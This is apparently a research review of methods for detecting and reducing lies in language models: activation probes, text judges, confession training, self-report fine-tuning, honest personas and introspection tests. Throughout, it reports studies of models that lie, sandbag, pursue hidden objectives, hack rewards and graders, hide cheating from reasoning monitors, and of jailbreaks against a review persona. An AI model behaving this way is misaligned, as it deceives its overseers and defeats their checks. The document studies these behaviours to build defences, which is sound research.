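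Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this game until it lied to the rival every time. The probe fitted to ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, an almost perfect reversal. A probe fitted to both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may only have detected a stored copy of the input. Still, a score far below chance does not show that the activations no longer encode the truth. It is unknown whether the same confusion caused EleutherAI's reversals.

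A probe meant to detect truth can detect other features instead in the same way. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction while the false one, "[11]", follows it. The other two tests separate truth from what the model is likely to say and from what a character in the prompt believes. Each of eight probes from earlier work failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after the researchers expanded its training data to include answers that conflict with instructions. They designed it with these confusions in mind, so its success is weaker evidence that it would avoid confusions nobody has thought of yet.

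A model may still have a general representation of truth when probes fitted to one task fail on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argued for something close to the opposite, because its probes generally failed to transfer between tasks and used different directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted to any one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, worked on the other four. These probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. But a single probe fitted to all the kinds together did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies, so there was a shared signal that the narrower training sets had not been enough to find.

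This helps a trainer only moderately, because the trainer would need labelled examples of each kind of lie. Training may also move the signal. Probes fitted to the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before chat training, and 0.62 afterwards.

Detectors that work with text have a similar problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer questions such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter, instead of using activation probes. When the conversation is the model's own, that answer is a self-report, so the study also tests whether a model can learn to report lies from labelled examples.

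To get the examples, they put open models under pressure in 12 settings and looked for answers that contradicted what the same model said when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases and changed about a quarter of the labels. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it included. On types it left out, AUROC levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely above the untrained model's score with a prompt. Transfer seemed to depend on whether the types of lie resembled each other on the surface. Training on denials of one ability helped with deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

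Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some labels may refer to a cause the model cannot report. In one setting, a star beside a wrong answer led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice from the content of the question. If the process that writes the justification has no access to the star's effect, training the model to answer "yes, I lied" can only teach it what such conversations look like. Consistent with this, models detected lies better when asked about another AI's conversation than when asked about their own. The labels may also be wrong, because a model that changes its answer under pressure may be reacting to a cue, or its belief may have changed with the context. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers can't confidently label enough cases as deceptive or honest to evaluate any such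 detector.

Larger models did much better without any fine-tuning. With simple prompts, Qwen3 235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. EleutherAI's competition entry gave the conversation to a separate 9-billion-parameter judge. It averaged 0.926 from text alone and 0.945 when it also used the suspect model's internals.

However, a judge can score well from text that does not reveal the lie. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer. Three judges still separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the judge could answer the question predicted whether a denial was false even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew.

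### Using a detector's verdict as the reward

Suppose a trainer has a probe that outputs g, and rewards a stated confidence q with −(q − g)². The model then does best by reporting the value it expects the probe to give. If g tracks the difficulty of the question, the model learns to report difficulty. The same analysis applies to this probe as to the judge who trusted long answers.

Researchers have mostly used probes to reward true statements, not reports of internal states. In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023) built reward models from truth probes and used them to fine-tune Vicuna, an open chat model. Truthfulness improved, but the paper defined it narrowly, as accuracy on selected questions with two possible answers.

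Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied the idea to longer text. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the output of Gemma 3 12B. The model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. The labels for all these probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with a web search. Computing the reward with probes was about 90 times cheaper than asking Gemini each time.

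The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model writing more accurately on its own. Another 35 came from the model continuing more carefully after corrections were inserted into its unfinished text, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't improved by saying less. Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the results, so any systematic error in its fact-checking would count as success.

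When the researchers used probes to choose the best of 256 attempted corrections, they did nearly 15 percentage points better than when they used Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations held information about the quality of its corrections that its grades did not reflect. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma was only prompted to grade, so the gap might shrink if Gemma were trained to give the grades.

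Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less favourable case, in which people prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it. They built 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. They fitted a linear probe to detect lies using 5% of the data, then used it to label the rest. A truthful reply was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. They turned these values into simulated preferences, in which the truthful reply was preferred 88% of the time over a detected lie and 27% of the time over an undetected one.

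If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, so telling the truth is worth more when t exceeds one third. In practice, honesty required much better detection. After reinforcement learning on its own fresh responses, the model lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than 80% of lies, and 8% of the time in one run where the detector caught 95%. At lower detection rates, the same training could produce models that kept deceiving undetected.

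Off-policy training and a strong KL penalty also favoured honesty. In off-policy training, the model learns from a fixed set of paired replies instead of from its own attempts. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and never more than 65% of the time even with the weakest detectors, according to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the work. The KL penalty penalises the model for drifting from an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the penalty cut the rate of deception under reinforcement learning from as much as 95% to as little as 25%.

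Cundy and Gleave recommend using all of these together, with a detection rate above 90% and a separate detector kept out of training as a check. Their evidence comes from one dataset, simulated human preferences and models of up to 8 billion parameters that were already fairly honest. They also counted a reply as deceptive only if it contradicted facts in the prompt, which is easy to check. A statement such as "I changed that line to fix a bug" can't be checked this way for whether the model was really trying to fix a bug, because the prompt contains no facts about what the model was trying to do.

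Rewarding self-reports this way faces a further obstacle. During training, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. This keeps the reward stable, but it also makes the score depend only on the text, because the probes never read the trained model's internal state. That hardly matters for a factual correction, but a report like "I am sure" would still be rewarded for how the transcript looks, not for whether it matches the state that produced it.

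To score a report against the internal state behind it, a trainer would have to read the activations of the model being trained, and those activations change during training. Prasad and colleagues found that their probes worked equally well on the model's activations after training. Jayabahu cites less encouraging results from four other models, where the average AUROC of deception probes outside their original domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that had not used the probes. A trainer relying on such a probe would need new labels to find out whether it still worked.

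## Does training models to admit faults and lies make them more honest?

Suppose a coding assistant rewrites a line so that a faulty program passes its tests, then reports, "I changed that line to fix a bug." A lie detector trained on other kinds of lies may miss this one. A trainer could instead teach the model to admit this kind of cheating and lying when asked.

A researcher at Anthropic who has worked on this kind of training distinguishes two hopes for it. The first is that practice at admitting faults will correct dishonest behaviour, so a model which would have denied cheating now admits it, even in situations unlike its training examples. The second is that training can give the model an extra output channel, such as a marked block of text or a report on request, where dishonesty never earns a reward. The model might still flatter users or exploit a careless grader in its ordinary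 answers, but it would have no incentive to mislead anyone in that channel.

### Practice at admitting wrong answers

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to correct dishonest behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They used 385 school-level questions, each in two short conversations, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained the model on both the answers and the replies, so it learned to make some mistakes as well as to admit them.

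They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it had to tutor a user while making sure the user received a suspicious link, and its instructions told it to keep this secret. Afterwards they asked whether it had hidden goals, and scored the replies with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of admissions that were true, and R is the share of cases with a hidden objective in which the model admitted it. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. After fine-tuning, F1 averaged 0.98 over four tasks, and the model claimed to have a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases without one. When questioned further, it revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The fine-tuned model pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as before.

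These reports needed little introspection, because the hidden objective was written in the model's prompt. The fine-tuned model detected hidden objectives almost as well in transcripts from the original GPT-4.1 as in its own, though it recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with a cover story in the prompt. An objective acquired in training would be a harder test, since the model might pursue it without being able to describe it.

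Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, GPT-4.1 followed the system instruction 72% of the time before fine-tuning and 61% afterwards. Li and colleagues think this drop contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. They recommend future tests in which an honest answer breaks no instruction.

They also varied the training data to find out what made the admissions carry over.

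| What the training examples taught | Effect on reports of hidden objectives |
|---|---|
| To give some wrong answers and admit them | Near-perfect detection |
| Only to admit wrong answers already in the conversation | Much weaker detection on two of four tasks, and no details recovered |
| The same, with a prompt telling the model to answer falsely | Effect partly restored |
| On hard questions, to report what the answer key implies | Effect mostly gone |
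| On hard questions, to report what the model appears to believe | Effect largely restored |

Training on admissions alone did little, apparently because there was almost nothing to correct. Before any training, GPT-4.1 was already right 99% of the time about whether the answer in the conversation was true. Teaching it to give wrong answers, without training it to admit them, cut this to 72%. In supervised fine-tuning on a yes-or-no reply, each example shifts the model's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the target reply. If we treat the two accuracies as probabilities, this factor rises from 0.01 to 0.28. Training on honest reports that the model would have given anyway should therefore bring little improvement elsewhere.

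The hard questions bear more directly on whether training rewards an internal state or a proxy. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer, and treated that answer as its belief. Two training datasets used the same questions and answers with opposite labels. One followed the answer key, so it taught the model to report accurately that its belief was false. The other taught the model to give reports that matched its belief, though they were wrong by the key. Only the second kind of training mostly carried over to honesty about hidden objectives. Since the datasets differed only in their labels, the difference in results must come from how the labels related to something in the model. "Belief" here means only the answer the model gives consistently.

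### Anthropic's comparison of methods

A broader comparison appeared on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research round-up, it covered 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to the tests raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%, the best result, which still left about a third of the answers dishonest.

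The sources disagree about which data produced the 52%. The Anthropic researcher attributes it to self-report examples, in which the model admits to earlier deception, while the round-up attributes it to general honesty training, in which the model answers honestly despite a prompt that encourages it to deceive. The study used both kinds of data, so the figure is stronger evidence for honesty fine-tuning in general than for practice at confessing. Anthropic later found that one of the data files it released with the study contained only dishonest replies, though it does not believe its own experiments used that file.

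The study also tested lie detection. Asking a model to classify its own statements as true or false gave an AUROC of 0.82, and asking a version with honesty fine-tuning gave 0.88. Probes, steering and a separately trained honest persona all did worse than these simpler methods.

### A channel where dishonesty earns nothing

The hope for a separate channel comes partly from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some have written "let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a grader, then presented the result as ordinary work. Trainers usually reward only the answer, so a model gains no reward by leaving its plan out of the reasoning. If the reasoning can be honest when the answer is not, perhaps reports in a channel built for honesty could be too.

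Anthropic's researchers trained models to be honest inside a specially marked block. In some versions, they trained the models to write in the block in a style unlike the assistant's. In others, they trained the models to lie as the assistant in response to the same questions they answered honestly in the block. None of these versions beat the simpler method of training the assistant to be more honest in ordinary conversation and adding the markers only at test time. The models still lied in the block about the same information they lied about elsewhere, even though training had never rewarded lying in the block.

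*AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises another experiment, which suggests why a channel may be hard to isolate. Researchers gave models a task that they could complete only by cheating, and penalised them when their visible outputs mentioned reading the code that checked the work. The penalty never applied to the models' private reasoning, yet mentions of cheating in that reasoning fell from about 80% to about 10%. The models still completed the task more than 95% of the time, so they were still cheating.

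The researchers identify two causes of this spillover. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a change that makes outputs look innocent can do the same to the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning also makes an innocent-looking output more likely, so training rewards it indirectly. Using separate models for reasoning and output, and preventing the output's reward from updating the reasoning, preserved more of the evidence. On a mathematics task, these measures together kept detection at about 40%, compared with 5% under standard training. The first cause could also make a confession dishonest if the same weights produce both it and a dishonest answer.

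### Do better confessions mean more honesty?

OpenAI's researchers have tried the separate-channel approach with a more capable model, GPT-5-Thinking, during its ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI's informal account of the work starts with the problem that a single score has to cover an answer's correctness, completeness, honesty and style, so a model can learn to write answers that only look good.

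The remedy in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* is to have the model write a confession after its answer, and to have a separate reward model score only that confession. A system message prompts the model to list the instructions and constraints that the answer should have satisfied, assess whether it satisfied each one, and note any uncertainties or hard judgement calls.

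The reward still comes from a judge, but the judge can check an admission of a specific fault more easily than a denial. If the coding assistant writes "I changed the test so that it would pass", the judge can look at the test. A report that nothing went wrong is about as hard to verify as the original answer. Honest admissions may therefore be the easiest way to earn reward when the judge can find the fault or the model can't predict which faults the judge will miss. But if the model can predict this, denying a fault the judge will miss will earn the same reward as truthfully reporting that an answer has no faults.

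Confessions improved somewhat with training, and the Anthropic researcher and the OpenAI researchers have publicly debated why. The Anthropic researcher pointed out that the untrained model already confessed well and that the training tasks put no obvious pressure on it to conceal anything in a confession. The OpenAI researchers had examined the trained model's failed confessions and found confusion and ambiguity, but no deliberate omissions. They then repeated the check on the untrained model and again found no deliberate omissions, so in the cases they examined, training can't have improved confessions by removing them.

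The improvement could instead come from greater thoroughness, or from learning what the judge likes. The authors responded to the second possibility by noting that they had used different judging instructions for training and evaluation. The judge rated a confession's overall accuracy in training but answered a narrower question in evaluation, such as whether the report revealed that the model had deliberately given wrong answers. The evaluation tasks were also unlike the training tasks. The Anthropic researcher accepted this and withdrew the suggestion that the model had merely learned the training judge's threshold.

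The paper acknowledges that length could still matter. The training judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer report has more sentences that an evaluator might read as admitting a particular fault. If length explained the gains, false admissions should also rise, and on some evaluations they did rise slightly. For illustration, if training raised true admissions from 80% to 90% and false ones from 5% to 15%, the gap between the two rates would stay at 75 percentage points, but a chart of true admissions alone would show an improvement.

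The best reply in the paper is an experiment in which the model did learn to cheat. It had to write lines with a set number of words, and a weak grader often missed wrong counts. At first the grader caught about half of the faulty answers, but it caught fewer as the model learned to exploit it. Over the same period, the model's rate of confessing to wrong counts rose to nearly 100%, so rewarding it for answers that fooled the grader had not taught it to hide the cheating in its confessions.

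To show that confession training caused the improvement, the authors would need to repeat the experiment without it. They expect that confessions would then stay the same or get worse. The Anthropic researcher expects them to stay the same or perhaps improve, because in unpublished coding experiments, models that learned to cheat seemed no more likely to hide it when asked. Both sides think the comparison would be valuable, but the authors could not promise to run it, for technical reasons. The Anthropic researcher also wants a test in which the untrained model confesses dishonestly, and another that asks for the confession as an ordinary follow-up question, to see whether the special channel makes a difference.

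Thoroughness would still be useful, because a user benefits from learning that the assistant changed a test, whether the model had been hiding the change or had failed to check for it. But training that makes a model check more carefully may not help if the model knows about its fault and has a reason to conceal it.

### When a false statement may not be a lie

To measure honesty, researchers have to know what a model believes as well as what is true. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues therefore score honesty separately from accuracy. If a model believes that a treaty dates from 1498 but says 1494 under pressure, it has lied, even though 1494 is correct. A test that checks only accuracy would score the lie above the honest answer. Among the models they tested, larger ones had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Many leading models did well on truthfulness tests but still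 lied readily under pressure.

MASK relies on neutral questions to reveal what a model believes. This can fail for models that researchers have fine-tuned to lie, because the training may change the neutral answer too. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, illustrates the problem with an example from Smith and Chughtai. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might have come to believe the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence by reflex, without representing it as true or false.

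Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive or conceal. For most, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers had generally checked that the models showed the intended behaviour, but not whether they believed something contrary to what they said. Checking this is circular, because anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it states has already detected the lie. Test sets may therefore favour lies that are easy to detect.

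The researchers partly solved this by training 13 reasoning models, built on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, that reveal the belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One group infers the user's gender and tailors its advice accordingly, but denies knowing the gender when asked. Another deliberately underperforms at mathematics. Because training had also shaped the reasoning, the researchers tested the models on new tasks that required the belief without asking about it. The first group showed the gender-dependent behaviour on 60–78% of these prompts. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics model reasoned about underperforming.

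They then tested four lie detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest statements that a detector classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Median balanced accuracy on models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of answers to unrelated follow-up questions | 0.50 |
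| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations after someone asks "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |

The first three had medians of 0.81–0.85 when prompts, not training, made the underlying models lie. The judge's success is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. The Did-You-Lie probe's results are more informative, because it worked well when a prompt told a model to conceal the user's gender and failed only when the researchers had trained the model to do so. The fine-tuning must have changed the signal that the probe depended on.

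This makes the rise from 27% to 52% in Anthropic's study harder to interpret, because three of the five test settings behind it used models that researchers had trained to lie. If such a model repeats a false statement by reflex, honesty fine-tuning could weaken the reflex without making the model's statements follow its beliefs. If the model has come to believe the statement, a truthful report of its belief would count as dishonest. The figure still shows that honesty training can undo some trained falsehoods on unrelated subjects, but it may overstate or understate the change in honesty.

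Researchers can also look for cases where the truth is on record and the model can be shown to work it out. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* proposes using a collection of blog posts that records each blogger's gender. With careful prompting, a model identifies the gender correctly in about 80% of paired comparisons. Ordinary training may discourage it from revealing such guesses, for example by penalising answers that invade privacy.

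### Models that censor political topics

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies falsehoods that researchers had not planted for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often make false statements about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 topics, selected ones that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, and kept 90 of those for testing. They had more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

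After fine-tuning on examples of general honesty, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, answered each test question ten times. The share of facts that it stated more often than it contradicted rose from 26% to 73%. The training data did not mention the censored topics, so the model must have known these facts already.

Part of this gain may come from weakening the censorship training rather than from teaching honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies, also made the answers more truthful, though less so than the honesty data. Putting unrelated chat examples in the prompt helped too, but not all fine-tuning did. Training on the same Alpaca questions with replies from DeepSeek, another censored model, made the answers less honest.

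The researchers also asked the models to judge their own untrained answers. When told an answer came from another model, the Qwen models classified it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these topics. Asking a model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased worked less well. Qwen3 32B confessed to more answers that were truthful, and the 8B model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The 8B model therefore had the knowledge it needed to assess its answers but did not use it properly when confessing.

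This gap seems a natural target for self-report training. General honesty fine-tuning slightly improved the 8B model's classification of answers but did not improve the 32B model's. Casademunt and colleagues suggest training directly for lie detection instead. Even then, a model could learn that a statement about Tiananmen Square is false without learning to report why it made the statement.

One of the most effective prompts set up a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" then gives a different one. When the Qwen model wrote as the "Unbiased AI", it supplied facts that it withheld as the "Chinese AI". Training a separate character to report honestly might therefore work better than trying to make the assistant honest.

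### Training a second persona to review the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put an honest persona into a low-rank adapter, as Anthropic later did with its introspection adapters for reporting learned behaviours. The main model responds with the adapter off. The researchers then turn the adapter on and insert a message telling the model to review what it did, and the persona writes a review ending in PASS or FAIL. The main model never receives the review, so training the persona can't change the main model's answers. Confession training and self-report fine-tuning lack this guarantee because they alter the weights that produce the answers.

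Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces the training labels. It writes each task with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encourages a fault such as flattering the user. The target model responds, and Claude reviews the response knowing both prompts and both results. Dietz and colleagues gave Claude this context because a reviewer that saw only the output would teach the persona to imitate an outside reviewer, much like the human simulator in the vault example. The context reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because Claude still infers the model's motive from text. The persona also sees the system prompt that produced the response, so it may be able to predict Claude's verdict without using the main model's internal state.

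The main test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One bias favoured responses that gave countries' populations in brackets. Half of the responses in the test set showed one of these biases.

| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
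| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Persona trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Persona trained on the trained model's own responses | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |

The paper compares its 96% accuracy with a baseline of nearly 0%, but the 96% is an average over both kinds of response. On that measure, the model without the persona scored 50%, since it passed everything. The persona still did far better than either baseline. The version trained on the model's own responses had seen no examples of reward hacking or closely related faults, so its skill carried over from topics such as jailbreaks and oversimplification.

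It is less certain that the persona reports the state that produced each response. The biases are fictional, so ordinary Llama cannot recognise populations in brackets as a sign of one. The trained model learned about the biases, and a reviewer with that knowledge could spot them in anybody's text. To test whether the persona is only doing the same, researchers could show it responses in which another model mentioned populations for unrelated reasons. If it described these mentions as attempts to please its own reward model, it would be recognising a pattern rather than recalling a motive.

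A variant of the method gives some reason to doubt that the persona reads a trace of the original motive. Normally the adapter is active while the model rereads the response, which changes the activations slightly. In the variant, the researchers kept the adapter off until the review began, so the persona worked from exactly the activations that had produced the response. If it were reading a trace of the motive, we might expect this to help, but average accuracy fell to 85–87%. However, the variant also prevents the adapter from learning to amplify useful signals during rereading, so the drop doesn't rule out access to the original state.

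The written reviews provide some further evidence, since they often named the bias the model had exploited. When the researchers switched the persona on in an empty conversation, the model also frequently listed biases from its training. These lists could include false confessions. Cooney and colleagues found that ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, from the same model family, falsely admitted to hidden goals, training in concealment or gaming evaluations on 17–27% of yes-or-no questions. But a model is unlikely to guess a specific fictional bias by chance, so the lists are better evidence of hidden knowledge than a bare "yes". Dietz and colleagues did not count how often the lists were right.

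In tests on Qwen3 14B, the persona also outperformed linear probes, by 93.9% to 88.2% on topics from training and by 90.6% to 81.0% on other topics. It failed badly at detecting invented statistics unless its training included them. The researchers suggest that a model that flatters knowingly acts against the user's interests, whereas a model may invent a number without internally representing it as false. If so, there is no internal state for the training to bring out in such cases, and the persona has to learn a different skill.

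The persona can also be manipulated. Thirty jailbreak attempts aimed only at the main model never corrupted the review, but an automated attacker that targeted the review succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding the sentence "I note I am being jailbroken" to the review message protected Qwen3 32B through 50 further attempts, but similar changes did not help Gemma 3 27B.

The main results come from a single training run per configuration, and each reported score is the best of two to four review messages. Dietz and colleagues also did not train the assistant to give the same reviews itself when asked a follow-up question, so it is unclear whether a separate persona helps. In Anthropic's comparison, a separate persona had done worse than the simpler methods. Dietz and colleagues propose harder training in which the persona must report what the main model intended before seeing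 the response. The persona could not then reach the correct verdict by spotting populations in brackets.

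## What do models learn when their answers are checked against their own behaviour?

When a coding assistant reports "I changed that line to fix a bug," the trainer cannot see what it was trying to do, but can check what it does under other conditions. For example, the trainer can delete the failing test from the prompt and run the assistant again. If the assistant now leaves the line alone, the test caused the change, and the report was misleading even if nothing in the original transcript showed that.

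The trainer asks the model a counterfactual question, such as "Without the test, would you still have changed the line?" The trainer then removes the test from the input and runs the model again, usually several times because outputs vary. The answer is rewarded for matching what happened, so no judge has to decide whether it sounds sincere. If the model changes the line in 2 of 10 runs, an answer giving a probability of 20% gets the best score.

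A label based on a model's behaviour is only a proxy for its internal state. But because the label comes from the model itself, it can differ between two models that would write identical explanations. A model can still answer correctly without drawing on its own computation, if it has learned from the training examples how such a model usually behaves.

### Comparing a model with an outsider trained on the same records

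Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced a test to tell these apart. They recorded how one model, A, behaved, and trained A to predict that behaviour. They also trained a second model, B, on the same records of A. Both models then answered new questions about A:

own-model advantage = A's accuracy about A − B's accuracy about A

Researchers train model A to predict its own behaviour, and model B, the cross-trained model, to predict A's behaviour from the same records. If the records contain everything that helps, B should do as well as A. If A does better, it may have privileged access to information about itself. A might also just be the better learner, so researchers usually swap the roles and check whether B predicts itself better than A predicts B.

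The models had to predict a property of a response they had not yet given, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. In two of the comparisons, models trained on their own behaviour were right 48.5% and 49.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 36.6% for the cross-trained models. Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning, and its predictions stayed accurate, which memorised records of the old behaviour could not explain.

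The advantage was limited to simple tasks. On a test of sycophancy, which matters more for oversight, the model trained on itself scored 74.5% and the cross-trained one 76.5%. A model could also gain the advantage by computing the response it would give and then extracting the property in question (self-simulation). This uses internal information, but the trainer learns only what the model would output, not why.

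Lindsey describes an objection from Song and colleagues, who argue that models predict other models better the more closely they resemble them. Model A resembles itself most, so its advantage in predicting its own behaviour would be the extreme case of this pattern. This seems compatible with self-simulation, because a model that answers by working out its own response should be most accurate about itself and fairly accurate about similar models. Whether this counts as "privileged access" matters less to a trainer than whether the model's report changes when its own computation changes.

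### Reporting preferences that researchers implanted

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models to report what drove their choices, which goes further than predicting an output. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 characters, a design that Atkinson and colleagues later used with an open model. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always chose the option with the higher total

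Σ wᵢ oᵢ

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, put on a common scale. The models saw 50 choices per character and never saw a weight.

Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models had adopted by having them make 50 new choices per character and fitting a statistical model to the results. These learned weights correlated 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to consider a choice and report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model saw none of its own choices in these conversations, so it could not infer the weights from them.

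| Whose reports | Correlation with learned weights, GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The labels were the intended weights, which only approximated what the model was doing.

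The first row rules out guesses from common sense, but the models could still have learned facts about the characters. Training on Macbeth's choices might teach a model that Macbeth likes high ceilings, just as it might learn this about anyone else, and the model could repeat that fact without drawing on whatever drives its choices. The cross-training test can't help here, because a second model trained on the same choices would acquire the same preferences and would no longer be an outsider. Preferences the models already had are therefore a better test, and Plunkett and colleagues found that training on reports made the models more accurate about those too.

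### Explanations that follow current behaviour instead of the labels

In all such training, the trainer collects the labels from the model before training, and training then changes the model. By the end, the labels describe the original model rather than the trained one. This is a problem for the trainer but useful for research, because it separates a state from its proxy in a way that researchers can measure.

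Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, took advantage of it. (This is a different team from the one that trained Llama 3 8B to state calibrated confidence.) They mainly used Qwen3 8B and three tasks:

- In the hint task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a suggested answer, and must say what it would answer without the suggestion.
- In the story task, it judges whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly, and must say whether a different framing would change the verdict.
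- In the refusal task, it must say whether it would still refuse or comply without a description of the user's role.

A typical label reads "The response would change to B". The training loss has two parts:

L = E[ −log p(e | q) ] + λ · E[ KL( p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x) ) ]

The first part trains the current model p to answer question q with explanation e, where every explanation is based on the behaviour of the original model p₀. The second part penalises p for responding to ordinary inputs x differently from p₀. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

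Even with the penalty, behaviour drifted somewhat. The researchers therefore scored each explanation against both the original model's behaviour and the trained model's current behaviour. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanation matched the current one 79% of the time on hints, 82% on stories and 63% on refusals. So the trained models explained their own behaviour better than that of the original model, which had supplied their labels. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, explanations matched the original model's behaviour better.

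On the hint task, the trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the first model's new behaviour and explanations. This copy predicted the first model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time, so the new behaviour was no easier for another model to predict. The copy was also much more similar to the first model than most cross-trained models are to the models they explain, since both started from the same network. It also explained its own behaviour better than the first model's.

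A likely reason is that the network can answer by reusing computation it already performs. To predict what the original Qwen would say without the hint, the network could store a separate model of the original Qwen, or it could work out its own answer and report that. The second method scores almost perfectly as long as the penalty keeps the network similar to the original Qwen. The worry in the vault example was that a human simulator might be easier to learn than a direct translator, but here the reporter that follows the model's own computation seems to be easier to learn.

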